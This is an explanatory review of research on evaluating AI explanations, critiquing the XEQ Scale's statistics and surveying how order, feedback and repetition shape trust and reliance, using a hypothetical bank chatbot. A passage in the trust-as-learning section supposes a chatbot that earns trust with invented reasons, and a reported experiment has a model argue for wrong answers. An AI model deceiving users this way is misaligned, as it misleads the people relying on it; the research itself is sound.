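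Second, good videos scored higher than bad ones, with 71 out of 90 points against 58. Wijekoon and colleagues call this *discriminant validity*, as Hoffman and colleagues did in their test with eight volunteers. Psychometricians more often call it *known-groups validity*. For example, *Development of the Japanese Version of the Infertility Stigma Scale* uses that term when checking that people who have been infertile for longer report more stigma. Discriminant validity usually means that a scale can separate different concepts, such as teachers' beliefs about inclusive schooling and their feelings about it in *The attitudes to inclusion and Teacher Efficacy for Inclusive Practices scales*.

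Even the bad videos averaged 3.2 per statement, slightly above neutral, so a bank whose chatbot scores 3.2 shouldn't conclude that the chatbot's explanations are adequate. Wijekoon and colleagues plan to use the scale on more than 100 real systems, so that a bank could see whether its chatbot is in the top 10% or the bottom quarter.

### How large the difference was

Wijekoon and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 1.76, meaning that the average scores for good and bad videos differed by 1.76 standard deviations. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a person's 18 ratings which kind of video they had watched. It was right 63% of the time on people who weren't in its training data, compared with 50% for random guessing. These two results don't fit together well, and the following calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the effect size is wrong.

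The paper gives a p-value of 1.13 × 10⁻⁹ for a standard t-test of the difference. With 238 people in two groups of similar size, this corresponds to a *t* of about 6.34. The effect size is then:

*d* = *t* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ≈ 6.34 × √(1/119 + 1/119) ≈ 0.82

The comparison may have included fewer people. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality Grounded in Psychometric Theory* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same figures for 203 participants. The other 35 were probably the retest participants. With 203 people, *d* would be about 0.9. The paper's other significance test, which allows for differences between the two systems, implies a *d* of about 1.

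If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the best cut-off between them classifies a share Φ(*d*/2) of people correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *d* = 0.82 this is 66%, close to the classifier's 63%. For *d* = 1.76 it would be 81%.

An effect size of 0.8 is still large by the usual standards, so the scale does distinguish these videos. But the error could lead someone planning a study to recruit too few people. Using the reported figure, a bank would plan for about seven people per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this big. With the recalculated figure, it would need 20 to 25. It would probably need many more in practice, because two versions of a real chatbot are unlikely to differ as much as videos the researchers deliberately made good and bad. The 63% also means that one person's answers are weak evidence of whether their experience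 was good, so the scale is more useful for comparing groups than for judging individual conversations.

### Answering again after four weeks

*Test-retest reliability* is how similar people's scores are when they answer the same questionnaire twice about the same thing. Wijekoon and colleagues had 35 people answer their questionnaire about the CourseAssist videos twice, four weeks apart. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.756, which is respectable, although with so few people the true value could be from about 0.57 to 0.87.

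The paper's second measure of agreement is an intraclass correlation of 0.861. This matches the expected reliability of the *average* of two questionnaires that each have a reliability of 0.756 (2 × 0.756 / 1.756 = 0.861). The lower figure, 0.756, applies to a bank that surveys its staff once.

High reliability is desirable here because the videos stayed the same. With a real system, a trainee's score might change between the first week and the fifth because the chatbot's explanations no longer add anything, or because the trainee has noticed that they contradict each other. A lower correlation between the two scores could then mean that the scale is correctly detecting such changes.

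### Judging someone else's conversation

Researchers who use videos can be sure that everyone sees the same thing. Wijekoon and colleagues also chose participants who resembled the intended users. Students judged the chatbot for students. The people who judged the welfare website lived in social or affordable rented housing, and most of the eligible employment categories were part-time work or no paid work.

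But the participants didn't ask the questions in the videos, and they had no course to choose or application to appeal. They still had to say whether the experience had helped them complete their task and answered all their questions. They could only imagine being the user or judge how well the user had done. Their ratings could be higher than a real user's because they never had to struggle with the chatbot, or lower because they weren't interested in the answers.

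Interaction may also change how people use such scales. In one of the studies by Furby and colleagues, people who corrected the AI system's concepts gave lower ratings on several statements of the System Causability Scale, including those about understanding the explanations and finding no inconsistencies. They may have made corrections because they were confused, or making corrections may have shown them faults that others missed. Someone watching a video of their session might have rated it higher.

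### One factor or four

Wijekoon and colleagues used *factor analysis* to check whether a few underlying quantities, or factors, could explain the correlations between ratings. One factor dominated. Its *loadings*, which show how strongly each statement is related to the factor, ranged from 0.59 to 0.84. The highest was for "answered all my questions", one of the four statements the researchers nearly dropped. The lowest was for better understanding of how the AI works, which is surprising for a scale about explanations.

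The researchers then assigned the statements to their four dimensions and found that each had a loading of at least 0.5 on its own dimension. They conclude that the four dimensions underpin the overall factor, but this doesn't follow. Since every statement has a loading of at least 0.59 on a single factor, almost any grouping would pass the same test, including a random one.

A better test would check whether a four-factor model fits the data better than a one-factor model, as *The impact of informal control on the innovation performance* does for four concepts in a study of women in technology jobs. It would also check whether the dimensions are distinct. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), for example, the two statements about the clarity of an explanation were more closely related to each other than to those about usability or satisfaction.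 The XEQ paper reports neither check. Boateng and colleagues also advise looking for factors in one sample and confirming them in another.

The single factor may be a general impression, good or bad, that affects every answer. Other studies show signs of this. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations on qualities such as feasibility, consistency and completeness, and explanations that scored well on one tended to score well on the others. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 80 people filled in separate questionnaires about the software, their trust in it and its explanations. How practical they found the software correlated at 0.67 with both their trust and their opinion of the explanations. The qualities themselves could be related, since a clear screen also makes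 explanations clearer. But older people in the same study reported more trust, so a difference between two groups of users may have nothing to do with the system.

The wording of the XEQ Scale makes the problem worse. All 18 statements are favourable, so someone who tends to agree with statements gives high scores on every dimension. The usability questionnaire that inspired the System Causability Scale alternates between favourable and unfavourable statements, which cancels out much of this tendency, but some people misread the unfavourable ones.

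### Trust counted as learning

Only one of the four learning statements is about how the AI system works. Another is that the experience helped build trust in the system. A chatbot that gains people's trust with invented reasons would therefore score higher on learning than one whose honest answers make them cautious.

The fulfilment dimension includes a similar statement, that the information showed the AI performs well. It seems to come from a neutral statement among the original 32, that the experience showed how accurate the system is. If the bank's model is often wrong, an explanation that makes this clear should get a high rating on the original statement and a low one on the new version. Erik, the trainee who accepts every recommendation without understanding the model, could easily score higher than Dana on both.

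The learning scores are also self-reported, and people's sense of their own understanding often differs from their test results. People may also be unable to judge how much their feeling of understanding has changed. At the end of their study, He and colleagues asked participants whether their understanding had improved over the tasks, which required participants to remember how well they understood at the start. Zhang and colleagues avoided relying on memory in the EMCEE experiment by asking the same questions before and after the conversation.

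None of the three scales has a statement about repetition. Hoffman and colleagues dropped their statement about irrelevant details, and Wijekoon and colleagues' panel rejected statements that the duration was appropriate and that all parts of the experience were necessary. Users can report that they got too little detail, but they cannot directly report that the third explanation only repeated the first. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations*, people rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. A scale for multi-shot explanations could address the gap simply by using the same format for the number of explanations.

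### One rating at the end or several along the way

People rate a whole experience from memory, which doesn't weigh every moment equally. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense and final moments. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment in which participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand there for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When they had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one, although it contained more pain.

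Suppose a loan applicant would rate six answers from a chatbot at 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 2. The average is 3.8. If the applicant rated the whole conversation from memory, giving equal weight to the peak (5) and the end (2), the overall rating would be 3.5. If the poor answer had come first instead, the average would be the same, but the overall rating would be (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. A bank could therefore raise its score by one point by changing only the order of the answers.

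The rule's second part is *duration neglect*, which *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* defines as the limited influence of an experience's length on how people remember it. If it applies here, ratings given at the end will depend little on whether a chatbot takes 20 minutes or an hour to explain a decision.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to explanations. Much of the early evidence comes from studies of pain and of short film clips that people rated continuously with a slider. *From Experience to Memory* reviews this history and asks whether the peak-end rule holds for more complex experiences. *Mental effort and discomfort* offers a closer comparison because it studies a demanding mental task. The peak and the end both helped predict how much effort people remembered, but so did the average. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust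 in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research on ordinary days in which the average was the best predictor and people largely ignored the end. Reading about credit decisions is more like an ordinary day than like holding a hand in cold water, so the effect may be small.

The same paper cites evidence that the influence of peaks and ends fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, when people rely more on what they generally know about it. A bank that surveys one branch on the day and another a month later would therefore be comparing two kinds of judgement.

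Ratings during the experience avoid most memory problems and show which explanation went wrong, but they take more work. Participants in *APOLLO* (2024) filled in eight questionnaires, two after each of four warnings about phishing emails. Frequent questions could also change what people notice. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* describes an experiment in which people gave films similar overall ratings whether or not they had also rated them moment by moment. However, moving a slider during a film is less disruptive than stopping to consider whether an explanation was consistent with the last one.

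A reasonable compromise is to ask one question after each of a few randomly chosen explanations and give the full questionnaire at the end. The bank could skip the earlier questions for half its trainees to check whether those questions change the final scores.

Which rating matters more depends on the decision. A bank that wants to know if people will use its chatbot again can use the final rating, because their memory of the chatbot probably affects whether they return. The bank needs the ratings collected during use to find out which answers to rewrite.

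### The case for the scale and the missing test

Wijekoon and colleagues argue that existing measures mostly concern single explanations, and that developers need a common way to find out what is wrong with a whole experience. They imagine Jane, who manages an AI system that calculates motor insurance quotes. Sales staff complain that they can't justify the quotes to customers. Jane gives the questionnaire to staff and customers, and finds that staff rate the statement about completing their task particularly low. She adds another type of explanation, repeats the survey and sees the score rise.

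The scale could well be useful in this way, even if its four dimensions aren't distinct. Jane compares versions of one system among the same kind of users, and learns most from a single statement. Wijekoon and colleagues have also documented more about their scale, including its stability over time, than Holzinger and colleagues did about theirs.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two types of application, and were planning studies on X-rays and liver scans. They also did not compare XEQ scores with those from other scales. They explain that no earlier scale measured multi-shot experiences, and that they had taken some of their statements from the closest one, the System Causability Scale. Shared statements would have inflated the correlation, but the researchers could have compared XEQ scores with people's results on a simulation test, which shares no statements with the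 questionnaire. No independent validation of the XEQ Scale seems to have appeared yet.

The most important comparison would show whether XEQ measures anything that ratings of single explanations miss. The good and bad videos can't show this because their explanations differed in quality, so the Satisfaction Scale might have distinguished them equally well. Researchers could instead build two conversations from the same answers, one in a sensible order and one scrambled so that terms come up before they are explained. A separate group would rate each answer alone, so both conversations would have the same average rating. If people who used the sensible version gave clearly higher XEQ scores than people who used the scrambled one, XEQ would have detected a quality of the series.

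## How earlier explanations affect later trust and reliance

Scrambling a conversation can make it worse only if earlier answers change how people respond to later ones. *Carry-over* is this effect of earlier explanations or cases on a person's response to later ones. It can work through understanding, since an explanation that uses a term is easier to follow once someone has explained the term. It can also work through trust. A loan officer who finds three mistakes in the bank model's output on Monday may read its explanations more suspiciously on Tuesday.

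An *order effect* occurs if the same cases leave a different impression when seen in a different order. Suppose the model makes ten bad recommendations in 40 applications. If the officer ends up trusting it less when the ten come first than when they come last, the early cases carried more weight, which psychologists call *primacy*. If the officer trusts it less when they come last, the recent cases carried more weight, which is called *recency*. Past cases can still affect trust when there is no order effect, because an officer who saw no mistakes would probably trust the model more.

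### First impressions of an insect classifier

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photos of insects and other arthropods. Each photo came with a label, supposedly from an AI system, and a heatmap. An entomologist on the team had made the heatmaps by marking the parts she would use to identify the animal. Twenty-one of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photos, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

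The order of correct and wrong labels affected trust only among people who had studied entomology for at least a year, about half of the 111 participants analysed. Their trust started high and fell if they saw the correct labels first, but started low and hardly recovered if they saw the wrong ones first. One person who saw the wrong labels first noticed that the system "got much better towards the end", but by then distrusted it. Novices trusted the system regardless of the order and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they often couldn't tell that a label was wrong.

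The main result, a large difference in average trust over the eight ratings, is weaker evidence of primacy than it seems because the researchers asked participants to base each rating on everything they had seen so far. An unbiased participant who reported the percentage of correct labels so far would average about 80% if the correct labels came first and 17% if the wrong ones did. The better evidence comes from the end of the experiment, when everyone had seen the same 40 photos. Experienced participants who had started with correct labels still gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had started with wrong ones. However, the effect of order on a final trust questionnaire narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055).

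*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) summarises another experiment, published by Nourani and colleagues in 2021. People who saw the AI system do well early formed a more accurate mental model of it, but they also relied on it too much and made more mistakes when they had to decide for themselves. People who saw its errors early underestimated what it could do. If this is right, neither order is better in every respect. A bank that starts its trainees on the model's successes might get officers who understand the model well but check it too little. Nourani, King and Ragan suggest showing new users a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs at the start, though they hadn't tested this.

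### Small effects in face detection

Other experiments found little or no effect of order. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed boxes that an AI system had supposedly drawn around faces in photos, in three rounds of 30 photos. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some people, fell by the same steps for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest, so everyone saw 18 errors in total.

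People noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, but their final trust didn't differ significantly between the three patterns. With about 51 people per pattern, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. What people had to do about errors in earlier cases did affect their later trust. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less than those who only marked them as right or wrong, perhaps because fixing a mistake makes it more memorable.

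Pesenti and colleagues thought neither line of research had settled the question. Honeycutt's team had relied on questionnaires, and the participants in the 2021 experiment had chosen which cases to look at and couldn't correct the system. Pesenti's team therefore ran two larger experiments, with 713 people in total. Participants saw heavily blurred photos, each with a box supposedly marking the part that had led an AI system to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

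In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 boxes, 60% of which were correct. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The three groups placed the boxes about equally well, and their ratings of the system's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical (3.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale).

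The one clear order effect concerned wrong boxes on hard photos. For these, people who had met most of the errors early drew boxes that overlapped with the system's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The difference is larger than it looks, because even someone who corrected every box perfectly would have had an overlap of 12.5%, as half the wrong boxes still covered a quarter of the face. Measured from that baseline, early errors cut undue agreement with the system by almost half. However, practice or tiredness could also have played a part, because the group with early errors met most of its wrong boxes in the first half and the group with late errors met most of them in the second.

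The second experiment had 354 participants and two blocks of 40 photos. In the first block, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were right, depending on the group. After a five-second wait, during which the researchers said they were updating the system, everyone judged the same second block, in which 60% were right. In that block, the groups agreed with the system equally often and rated it about the same. They differed only in how well they corrected wrong boxes, by one or two percentage points, a difference that Pesenti and colleagues say may be noise.

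### Twenty errors in a row

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed in how strong a first impression they created and how much people needed the AI system.

| Task | AI accuracy in the first part | Could people see the right answer themselves? | Effect of order or history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 95% or 0% of the first 20 | Experts often, novices less often | Experts' trust and accuracy estimates differed |
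| Faces, three rounds | 70%, 80% or 90% of the first 30 | Yes | None detected on trust |
| Blurred faces, one block | 40%, 60% or 80% of the first 20 | Usually, but less so on hard photos | Small, on hard photos |
| Blurred faces, two blocks | 40%, 60% or 80% of the first 40 | Usually, but less so on hard photos | None on trust or agreement |

It is hard to trust a system after it gets its first 20 answers wrong, but few real systems fail this badly. A bank's model is more likely to perform poorly for a week than to get every application wrong, so the moderate differences in the face experiments are more realistic.

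On the other hand, the face tasks were unusual because people could mostly do them without the AI system. Someone who can see the face doesn't need to decide whether to trust the box. A loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay, so earlier experience with the model can influence the decision more. Consistent with this, the order effect in the blurred photos appeared where the face was hard to find. But this doesn't explain why order mattered for entomologists and not for novices, who needed the system more. The likely reason is that novices missed many of the errors, so those errors couldn't give them a bad impression of the system.

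By the end of the two-block experiment, the three groups had seen 50%, 60% and 70% correct boxes, so their histories differed in overall accuracy as well as order. That makes the absence of an effect more impressive. However, the researchers had told people that the system had changed, which gave them a good reason to disregard what they had seen before. The result is therefore reassuring for a bank that announces a newly trained model, but it is only weak evidence about an officer who returns on Monday to the model they used on Friday.

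It is also unclear how much the groups' impressions differed after the first block. As a check, Pesenti and colleagues showed that average agreement with the system ranged from 42% to 70%. But agreement rises with the number of correct boxes even among people who pay no attention to the system's record.

This evidence bears only indirectly on whether earlier explanations change the effect of later ones. The insect heatmaps always marked sensible regions and only the labels were right or wrong, so that experiment varied the system's track record and not its explanations. In the face experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, the boxes were explanations, and seeing bad ones early made little difference to how people handled later ones. None of these experiments tested whether one explanation made the next easier to understand.

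### Impressions that drift while the AI stays the same

People's opinion of a system can also change over a series when its accuracy doesn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended the face experiment with accuracy fixed at 80%. The 107 participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Believing that the system was learning from their corrections made no difference.

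The researchers then switched to a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most. Its accuracy was again 80% throughout, but this time people thought it was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest the results differed because a misplaced box is an obvious mistake, while which words are relevant is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible guess. Whatever the reason, a researcher who saw perceived accuracy rise over three rounds could easily have concluded that the explanations were helping people appreciate a good system, even though the system had not changed.

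### Seven days with a scheduling tool

The experiments described so far each took place in one sitting. Few studies cover a longer series, and those that do often measure something other than what they first appear to measure.

Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, built a system that explains how it recognises people's body parts and poses in photos. The user sees a blurred photo and asks questions about it, and the system answers by making small circles of the photo sharp. It chooses each circle based on its estimate of what the user has understood so far. The system can detect a body part directly, infer it from smaller parts, or infer it from its surroundings. In an additional experiment, eight people used the system over several sessions and took a test after each. Their scores for direct detection improved significantly after about two and a half sessions, and their scores for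 the two kinds of inference after about four and a half.

Akula and colleagues call this score "reliance", but it comes from a simulation test, which measures how well people predict what the system will detect. It doesn't show whether they would act on the system's advice. The paper describes no comparison group for this experiment, so people may have improved through practice. Still, if the harder parts of a system take four or five sessions to grasp, a study with one session will find that explanations of them don't work.

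Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, followed people in real jobs. They gave 51 drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated how much they would earn. The drivers used it on seven days within a fortnight and answered questions about it each day. There were four versions:

- a basic version with an estimate for each hour and for the week
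- one with estimates for each day instead of the week
- one that gave ranges instead of single figures
- one with ranges and more cautious wording, which described what "a driver" would earn on average.

Before they had tried the tool, drivers who saw ranges trusted it more than drivers with the basic version (4.2 versus 3.3 out of 5). After seven days, trust was nearly equal in the two groups, at 3.5 and 3.6. A single survey on either day would have missed this change. The comparison over time is somewhat uncertain because the last survey used different questions and only 33 drivers completed all seven days.

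Trust was higher on days when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference shrank each day and was gone by the fifth. Drivers may have become less bothered by bad estimates, or the most disappointed ones may have left. First impressions may also have had a lasting effect. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said their first day or two influenced how willing they were to follow the schedule later. In the survey data, drivers who had a good first day reported half a point more trust at the end, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

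Drivers who trusted the tool less did not necessarily rely on it less. Those with the cautious wording reported the lowest daily trust of the four groups, yet they were significantly more likely to keep relying on the tool than those with the basic version. Across all versions, a driver's trust on a given day did not significantly predict reliance once the researchers accounted for whether the estimate had seemed accurate.

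But the measure of reliance was lenient. A driver counted as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. Someone who ignored the schedule all week, planned to keep doing so, and filled in the surveys for the money would have counted. The trial also varied how the tool presented uncertainty, not whether or how it explained its recommendations.

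### Five conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether earlier conversations affect later ones. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers counted how many students changed their minds.

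In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant won the final argument 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, nobody told the students the correct answers, and the assistant won 90%, 88% and 89% of the time in the same three cases.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made the last argument much harder for the assistant to win, because the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the question the student had been most confidently right about. Some students saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

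| Form of advice | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

This is strong evidence that history can change how people respond to the same kind of argument. The assistant's record made a difference of 46 percentage points with feedback, but no detectable difference without it. The apparent advantage of the assistant that had been wrong in the no-feedback condition may well be due to chance.

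In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the assistant that was always wrong as mistaken more often than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally readily.

The record also mattered for hints, which contain no argument. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between hints and conversations in how much the record changed the success rate, though the change was numerically larger for conversations. So students may mainly have learned how far to believe the assistant rather than how to judge its reasoning. If so, the carry-over is fairly crude, and could lead a person to reject a good explanation, or accept a bad one, because of the previous four.

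Most loan officers are more like the students who got no feedback. They may wait years to learn whether an applicant repays a loan, and if the bank refuses the loan, they never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. An officer could therefore use a poor model for a long time without losing confidence in it.

The experiments also suggest that people lose trust in an assistant more easily than they gain it. In a fourth experiment, which compared language models with human advisers, participants sided with the model in 83% of first disagreements, before it had a track record, and in 90% of disagreements after it had given four right answers. For human advisers, the figure rose from 50% to 51%.

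The conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment, and all five took place in one sitting. The assistant argued about physics and probability and didn't explain its own workings, so these weren't strictly explanations of an AI system. But a chatbot that defends a loan recommendation does something very similar, and an applicant or loan officer may find its defense as hard to check.

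### Beliefs that don't move

Even immediate feedback often doesn't visibly change what people believe about an AI system. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each time, participants saw the AI system's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the system was to be right in future.

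The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures:

new belief = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *p* is the person's starting belief, *c* and *f* are the numbers of right and wrong answers since then, and *S* is the number of observations the starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 70% with *S* = 10 should rise to 73% after one right answer, or fall to 64% after one wrong answer.

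On average, people moved their estimates about half as far as the rule recommends, but few people moved half as far each time. In 67% of cases the estimate didn't change at all, and when it did, it moved an average of 95% of the recommended distance. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly once something gets their attention, because looking only at estimates that moved excludes the weakest responses by definition.

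An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone has stopped learning either. In the example, one right answer should raise the estimate by less than three points, and a sixth in a row by only about one. People who think in steps of five or ten would have no reason to move the slider. Participants may also have been tired of being asked.

However, people whose estimates never changed ended up further from the system's true accuracy than the others. Both groups began with an average error of about 30 points, but the people who changed their estimates reduced theirs to 21. Estimates also changed a little more often in the first three trials of each task than later. This could be a sign of primacy, but under the rule, changes should be larger at the start anyway, because each answer is a bigger share of the evidence.

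The experiment was about feedback, not explanations, so it can't show whether a good explanation would have made people revise their estimates sooner. Kahr and colleagues studied reliance more directly, using repeated AI advice on legal cases. They found, according to Biswas and colleagues, that a model's accuracy and people's earlier experience with it both strongly influenced whether people relied on it.

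### Testing whether reliance follows accuracy

Rising trust is a good sign only if the AI system deserves it and people still notice when the system is wrong, though researchers often treat it as a sign that explanations work. The students whose assistant had been right four times had good reason to trust it, but two-thirds of them then let it persuade them to abandon a correct answer they had been sure of. Low trust isn't a reliable warning either, because the chatbot users who gave up the most correct decisions in the loan experiment by He and colleagues did not report the most trust.

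Suppose a bank looks at 100 applications on which an officer's first decision differed from the model's. The model was right on 70 and the officer on 30. The table shows the officer's decisions in the first week and two ways they might look after three months, on another 100 applications of the same kind.

| | First week | Later, version A | Later, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's decision when it was right | 42 of 70 | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
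| Accepted the model's decision when it was wrong | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accepted in total | 54 | 90 | 69 |
| Correct final decisions | 60 | 66 | 87 |

Reliance rises most in version A. The officer's decisions improve slightly, because the model is right more often than the officer. But the officer now accepts 90% of the model's decisions, whether right or wrong, and would have done better by accepting all of them. In version B, the officer relies on the model less and has learned when to overrule it. A bank that tracked only trust or total reliance might well prefer version A.

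To produce such a table, the bank has to know which decisions were right. It could use old applications whose outcome is known, although this limits it to people who received a loan. The applications at each stage should be equally difficult and contain the same share of model errors. Otherwise acceptance can rise simply because the applications were easier and the model made fewer errors, just as agreement with the boxes rose when more of them were correct.

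The bank should also test whether officers adjust their reliance when the model changes. In a training exercise, it could give some officers a less accurate version without telling them, and count how many applications they review before they start accepting fewer of its decisions. Other officers should keep the original version throughout, because officers' perception of a model's accuracy can drift even when the model stays the same.

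Akula and colleagues offer a complementary measure, in which people predict which cases the system will get right. They don't have to accept or reject its advice. *Justified positive trust* is the share of the system's correct answers that people expected to be correct, and *justified negative trust* is the share of its errors that they expected to be errors. An officer who expects every answer to be correct scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Looking at both scores reveals this blind trust, which their average would hide.

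If officers' reliance on the model doesn't follow its accuracy, asking them how often they think it is right can help explain why. Biswas and colleagues distinguish between feedback that doesn't change a person's estimate, feedback that changes it too little, and a changed estimate that doesn't affect behaviour. An officer whose estimate never moves might benefit from a running total, such as "right in 31 of the last 40 cases". An officer who knows that the model is often wrong and follows it anyway needs help deciding when to overrule it. The bank shouldn't ask after every application, because people who have to give a percentage 40 times may just repeat their last answer. Asking once every ten applications is probably enough.

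## Separating the effect of explanations from the effect of repetition

If a bank tests its trainees every week and their scores rise, the bank can't assume the AI's explanations caused the rise. The trainees have also had more practice, taken more tests and got used to the software, and some of the weakest may have left. Researchers have remedies for these problems, but most require more participants, more time or a less realistic study.

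### A thousand answers from 50 people

Suppose 50 trainees each predict the model's decision on 20 applications. The bank now has 1,000 predictions, but they contain less information than predictions from 1,000 different people, because someone who gets one right is likelier to get the others right too. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one person's answers are:

ρ = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

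It is 0 if answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person's answers are identical. With *m* answers per person, the *design effect* is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses this formula to calculate how many more students a study needs if it randomises whole seminar groups instead of individuals. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the bank's 1,000 predictions are equivalent to about 149 independent ones.

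Asking each trainee more questions barely helps. If the 50 trainees each judged 40 applications, the bank would have 2,000 predictions worth only 157 independent ones, and adding more applications could never raise that above 50/0.3 = 167. With 100 trainees and 20 applications each, the 2,000 predictions would be worth 299. The bank therefore needs more trainees, and recruiting them is usually the expensive part.

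This form of the formula applies when each person is in only one group. Truss and colleagues collected 1,782 ratings from 128 people, but everyone rated the charts both with and without an explanatory text. A generous rater is generous both times, so that tendency cancels out of the comparison. The remaining problem is that the text may help some people more than others. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) simulated data of this kind. Analyses that ignored such variation found effects that didn't exist in up to 20% to 50% of cases, instead of the intended 5%.

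### A model with a term for time

The simplest solution is to calculate one average per person and compare the averages, but this hides how people change. A *mixed model* keeps every score and estimates how much people differ. For a series of tests it could be:

score = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*E* + β₃*TE* + *u* + *vT* + *e*

*T* is the number of sessions a person has completed, starting from 0, and *E* is 1 for people who get explanations and 0 for everyone else. The other terms mean the following, with invented values:

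- β₀ is the average first score of people without explanations, say 50%.
- β₁ is how much those people gain per session from practice, from the tests and from watching the model, say 3 points.
- β₂ is the difference between the groups at the first test, before anyone has seen an explanation, say 1 point. Random assignment should keep it small.
- β₃ is the extra gain per session with explanations, say 4 points.
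- *u* and *v* are how far a person's starting level and rate of progress differ from the average for their group, and *e* is whatever remains.

After three sessions, people without explanations average 59% and people with them average 72%. Researchers who tested only the second group would attribute its whole 21-point rise to the explanations, although repetition alone would have produced 9 of those points. The *time-by-condition* term, β₃, isolates the other 12.

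The model assumes steady progress, but that can't last. At 7 points a session, the second group would pass 100% after the seventh session. Researchers can instead estimate a separate effect for each session, but this takes more data. For individual right-or-wrong answers, they can use a version of the model that predicts the odds of a correct answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used this version and also allowed for differences between patient cases, since some cases are harder for everyone.

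No simple formula gives the sample size needed for a mixed model, but researchers can estimate it by simulation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a mixed model to a pilot study with 57 people, used it to generate artificial datasets of different sizes, and found that 300 people would give at least an 80% chance of detecting the expected effects. A small pilot gives only rough estimates, so recruiting some extra people is sensible.

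### Practice, and tests that teach

To estimate β₁, researchers need people who do the same tasks without seeing explanations. Colin and colleagues used separate groups for this, as did *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), which randomly assigned people to get no explanation, a feature attribution, a counterfactual with exact values or a counterfactual with ranges. Participants then estimated both the right answer and the AI's answer in 30 trials without feedback, so they could learn little from the trials themselves. Only the counterfactuals with ranges improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation.

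Testing the same people with and without explanations takes fewer participants than testing separate groups, but people can't unlearn what an explanation taught them. *CoAX* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none over two sessions, and never put the condition without explanations second. This kept earlier explanations from influencing the results for that condition, but it also meant that all the cases without explanations came from the first session, when people had the least practice. A fair comparison would use only that session, which discards half the data.

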